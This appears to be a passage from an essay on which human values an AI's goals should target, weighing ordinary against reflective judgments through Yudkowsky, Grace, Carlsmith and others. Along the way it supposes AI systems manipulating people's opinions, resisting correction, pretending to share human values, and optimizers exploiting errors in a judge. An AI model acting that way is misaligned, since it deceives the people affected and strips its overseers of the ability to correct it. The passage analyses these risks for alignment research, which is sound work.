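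| Agreement with reflection | The machine scores each rescue as the user would after learning more and hearing the best objections | None, unless "reject" in the conclusion (7) means "reject on reflection" |

A machine can try to meet the first demand by learning from examples, and tests on ordinary cases, such as the surveys of everyday manners, can measure how well it has succeeded.

Those tests give little evidence about the results of a strong search. Yudkowsky explains why in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. When a machine has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail, and training can correct the belief. If its values fit every test case but go wrong elsewhere, no failed prediction reveals the error for training to correct.

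Reflection enters the argument only through the meaning of "values". Arbital's *Complexity of value* acknowledges that nobody can definitely establish that values are complex without first settling on an account of what they are, such as reflective equilibrium. That choice could undermine the argument. Ruth began with six judgments about lying that neither of her two principles fit, and one of her routes ended with the single rule "never tell a lie". If reflection usually simplified people's values like this, their reflective values might be short enough to write down, even though their ordinary judgments are not. The complexity claim is therefore safer as a claim about ordinary judgments.

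### A million plans

Suppose a system draws up a million plans for a job, and 10,000 of them (1%) are terrible. A judge that is wrong 1% of the time checks them all. It rejects 9,900 of the terrible plans and passes the other 100, along with 980,100 acceptable ones.

If the system then picked an approved plan at random, the chance of a terrible one would be about 1 in 9,800. But an optimizer picks the approved plan that scores best on its goal. If terrible plans score highest, it will pick one of the 100 that the judge mistakenly approved, even though the judge is 99% accurate. This could easily happen, since the exploding gas main moved the mother away from the building faster than any firefighter could have.

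The size of the search matters as much as the accuracy of the judge. If a share *b* of plans are terrible and the judge passes a share *e* of those, the chance that at least one gets through in a search of *n* plans is

1 − (1 − *be*)ⁿ.

With *b* and *e* both at 1%, the same judge gives very different results.

| Plans searched | Chance that a terrible plan gets through |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
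| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of accepting a terrible plan at 1% in a search of a million plans, the judge could pass only one in every million terrible plans. An open-ended optimizer searches without a fixed limit, so if the judge errs at any constant rate above zero, the search will eventually find a terrible plan that the judge passes.

A second judge helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. It would pass about one of the 100 terrible plans, whereas a judge that made the same mistakes would pass all of them. Language models make many of the same mistakes about manners, so a second model would probably help less than an independent judge would.

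Engineers could also make the search milder by using a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-ranked plans instead of taking the best. If the top 10,000 approved plans included all 100 terrible ones, the chance of picking a terrible one would be 1%. However, a quantilizer usually passes over the best plan, even when that plan is harmless.

### A reflective judge can fail in the same way

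If the judge instead predicted what people would say about each plan after long deliberation, and was still right 99% of the time, it would also pass 100 of the 10,000 terrible plans, and the optimizer would pick one of them. In practice this judge would probably be less accurate, because developers can check predictions of ordinary verdicts by asking people, but they have little more than deliberative polls to check predictions of reflective verdicts.

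The danger of a strong search is therefore a reason to make the judge reliable even on the cases the search picks out, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer reflective values to ordinary ones.

The first of two objections to this conclusion concerns plans that fool people. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that predicted their ratings perfectly would also predict high ratings for the cases that mislead them. Used as a judge, that system could agree with people every time and still approve a terrible plan, while a judge that predicted what people would think after learning the plan's consequences would reject it.

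This is a good argument for informing people, but it justifies only a small part of idealization. Someone who approves a plan without realizing that it will poison a river needs to be told that it will, but doesn't need better values.

The other reply concerns cases so unfamiliar that people have no settled opinion about them. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that nearly all moral systems agree on everyday matters, such as that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, but recommend wildly different things when taken to extremes. In Alexander's examples, extreme utilitarianism fills the universe with rats on heroin, while extreme religious morality has everyone singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

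A strong search might well reach cases like these, and people would have to reflect to work out what they thought of them. This is the best argument that strong search requires a reflective target. However, these are also the cases where reflection is most likely to lead people to different answers. A machine could also avoid such cases, and for that it would have to recognize that a case is unfamiliar, but it wouldn't have to know what people would eventually decide about it.

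### A machine with one job

A task AI can avoid such cases more easily than most systems because it has one bounded job to do without unacceptable side effects. Arbital's example is curing cancer without killing patients. The system has to recognize which outcomes complete the job and find a plan that reaches one without serious harm. Its user must also be able to confirm, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

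Arbital suggests that describing all this might be simpler than describing everything people value, and might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It presents coherent extrapolated volition as a target for an autonomous superintelligence, and advises against trying to build such a system first.

Surface norms may be enough for much of this work. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes a passage from MIRI's research agenda about a system that cures cancer by stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnapping test subjects. Communities everywhere punish theft and kidnapping, so a judge based only on what people condemn would flag most of this plan. The laboratories might be harder to judge, because norms about damage to the biosphere are less settled, but the judge could refer that part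 of the plan to the user.

Barnett relied on Arbital's distinction when a commenter told him that MIRI's writers had used "human values" to mean the output of CEV. He agreed that the full problem, as Yudkowsky imagined it, would require values at that level. But he thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on what a task AI needs, because it did what he meant, pointed out ambiguities in his requests and completed limited tasks safely.

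*AGI Ruin* supports Barnett on the target. Yudkowsky says that the difficulty does not lie in matching exact human values, and that he would accept a powerful system that completed a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. One does not need a theory of reflection to see that killing everyone fails this standard.

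Other writers describe his position as much stricter. According to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, people like Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth believe that an advanced AI's values must be "precisely right". The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if they refer to different kinds of AI. *AGI Ruin* distinguishes a sovereign from a corrigible AI. A sovereign acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes and accepts no correction, so it has to want exactly what people would want on reflection. A corrigible AI lets people correct it and need not share their exact values.

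Yudkowsky expects both approaches to fail on a first attempt, but thinks the sovereign is less workable because what it would have to learn is "too weird and complicated". Here he uses the complexity of human values as an argument against starting with a reflective target.

A bounded job can still involve a strong search. Yudkowsky thinks the first such system would have to do something large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example of the scale is destroying every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on, though he says he does not recommend it. He also thinks no human could check a plan for a job that large by reading it. If he is right, a task AI would need a judge that stays reliable under strong search, even if it never needed to know anyone's reflective values. Barnett's observations of GPT-4 were mostly about requests whose results a person could inspect, so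 they are good evidence about ordinary cases but much weaker evidence about a job like Yudkowsky's.

### A machine that shapes the future

An open-ended optimizer has no job to finish. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human "morals and metamorals" reliably and in detail. His examples each leave out one thing:

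- Without boredom, a mind might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time.
- If it valued feelings but not what they are about, it might feel that it had made a discovery, found love or helped a friend, without doing any of these things.
- Without any concern for conscious experience, it might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible.

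Most people would probably reject these futures as soon as they heard them described. The examples therefore show that a machine needs a complete account of what people value, and ordinary judgment might supply one. Arbital illustrates complexity with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which already includes adventure and novelty.

"Metamorals" go further than this list because they are the standards people use to revise their morals. Yudkowsky argues that improving human morals, rather than changing them at random, requires a criterion of improvement, and that this criterion exists only in human brains. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) similarly recommends that a machine learn human values in detail as a basis for further reflection.

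The reason for wanting metamorals is clearest if we imagine that England built a powerful machine in 1785 to maximize conformity with English norms. The machine would have had a reason to stop Bentham from publishing, because a change in the law against sodomy would have lowered its score. A task AI built that year might have done one unjust job, but people could have changed their minds before giving it another.

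This is a strong argument against fixing one era's norms in place, but it depends on how long a machine enforcing them stays in control and how firmly it resists correction, not on how complex the norms are. A machine that enforced the norms of 1785 forever would have been just as bad if they had consisted of a single short rule.

Another remedy besides reflection is to have the machine follow people's current judgments, measured again every year. Its target would then change when people changed their minds, without anyone having to predict where reflection would lead. But it might be easier for a powerful machine to change people's opinions than to satisfy them. To rule that out, its designers would have to decide which influences on opinion are legitimate, which is much like choosing a procedure for reflection.

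### How large an error is fatal?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that a machine's values have to be so precise. Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human values, such as boredom. Grace points out that this shows little about smaller errors, which seem more likely when a system learns from a great deal of data. By the same reasoning, human faces would be "fragile" because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but image generators rarely did, even in 2022.

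Some arithmetic supports Grace's distinction. Suppose that the value of a future is

√(*cn*),

where *c* is the share of resources that goes to comfort and *n* the share that goes to novelty. The best division is half and half, which gives a value of 0.5. A machine that cares slightly too much about comfort and divides resources 60 to 40 achieves 0.49, or 98% of the best possible result. A machine that ignores novelty altogether achieves nothing.

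But there is another kind of small error. Suppose that a machine gives comfort and novelty exactly the right weights but counts anything that *feels* new as novelty. At present, experiences that feel new usually are new, so few of its training examples would reveal the error. If the feeling is easier to produce than real novelty, a strong search will select the feeling every time. Real novelty then falls to zero, and so does the value of the future.

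Grace asks what a catastrophic difference between two very similar sets of values would look like, and this may be an example. It does not show that learned systems will make this kind of error. Grace thinks AI may learn human values closely, especially with more data, as long as training does not produce a system that only pretends to share them. More data would help here if it included cases where the feeling and the reality differ.

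The comparison with faces is also less reassuring for an optimizer. A face generator produces typical faces, and its users rarely ask for the image that scores highest for looking like a face. A system that imitates typical human conduct likewise doesn't search for the highest-scoring action. Grace suspects that many commercial systems will stay closer to imitation, because companies have little reason to buy a relentless optimizer if its side effects ruin the product. Accuracy under strong search would then be less urgent, at least for those systems.

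### Other people's ideal futures

Carlsmith has friends who accept futures of excellent feelings that don't correspond to anything real, and others who accept endless repetition of the best experiences. If they would still hold these views on reflection, *Value is Fragile* implies that their ideal futures would be nearly worthless to Yudkowsky.

Carlsmith explains that the theoretical argument for fragility applies to any two sets of values, not just those of a human and a machine. Two goals may agree on the options people normally consider but may diverge over the far larger range that a powerful optimizer searches. The option that scores highest on one goal might then be no better than average on the other.

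Classical utilitarians, for example, want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. The two groups share many friends and habits of thought, and they agree about most everyday choices. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might eliminate all life to prevent suffering.

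Carlsmith calls the hope that reflection would bring everyone to agree a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He does not accept the bleak alternative either, since he thinks many people would create a far better future than a machine that cared only about paperclips. He also says the argument for fragility is not airtight, because its defenders have yet to explain when and why similar goals stop agreeing.

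Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from human differences. If people's values differ even after reflection, then human values occupy a region rather than a single point. One person might also end up in different parts of that region, as Ruth did. A machine whose values fell inside the region would be no worse, on average, than some other human in charge. This is only modestly reassuring to anyone who fears what other people would do with unlimited power.

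These arguments make it hard to use fragility as a reason for choosing reflective values. If small differences in values are fatal, a machine that perfectly served one person's reflective values might be a disaster for everyone else, and one that acted only where all reflective values agreed might rarely act. If small differences are tolerable, a machine that approximated ordinary judgment well might also be safe, as long as people could still correct it.

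### A fixed floor with pluralism above it

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a target that would not require predicting humanity's final values. They want developers to train AI to be competent and to treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints that it may not sacrifice for better results. By lawfulness they mainly mean not helping anyone undermine predictable, impartial rules, for example by arranging a bribe. Within these constraints, systems could adapt to local customs and to legitimate disagreements, such as whether to prioritize growth or conservation.

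Kazeev and Phan chose these standards because each can be checked against something other than popular opinion. Forecasts can test accuracy, for instance, and comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities can test honesty. They reject present preferences as the main target because many of those preferences would violate the floor. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on the job is never justifiable.

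Some of Kazeev and Phan's other figures are weaker evidence of what people value. For example, they report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. This is a belief about a descriptive norm, and many who agree may disapprove of the practice. A model that learned injunctive norms might therefore refuse to help with some of the conduct that worries Kazeev and Phan.

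Kazeev and Phan also connect the floor to reflection, describing it as what people aspire to when they reflect on the kind of AI they would want to meet. They point out that CEV already presupposes accuracy and competence, since nobody can work out what people would want "if we knew more" without knowing more. But the floor rules out kindly lies that CEV would allow if humanity would approve of them on reflection. Of Ruth's three possible views, only the one that forbids every lie would fit this rule.

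A floor like this suits a task AI fairly well. It rules out many harmful shortcuts, and a system that cannot find an acceptable plan can refuse the job. But the system still needs to know ordinary values. Kazeev and Phan define competence partly as solving the user's actual problem, so a competent rescuer must know that the user wants the mother alive. They would also keep separate safety limits for requests that are lawful but harmful, which suggests the floor does not cover every danger.

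It offers even less guidance to an open-ended optimizer. A government could describe slavery accurately and enforce its slave laws predictably, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that a predictable law may be unjust. They warn against binding AI to current values, and their floor might help reformers by keeping the facts available, but whether slavery should end would still depend on values the floor leaves out.
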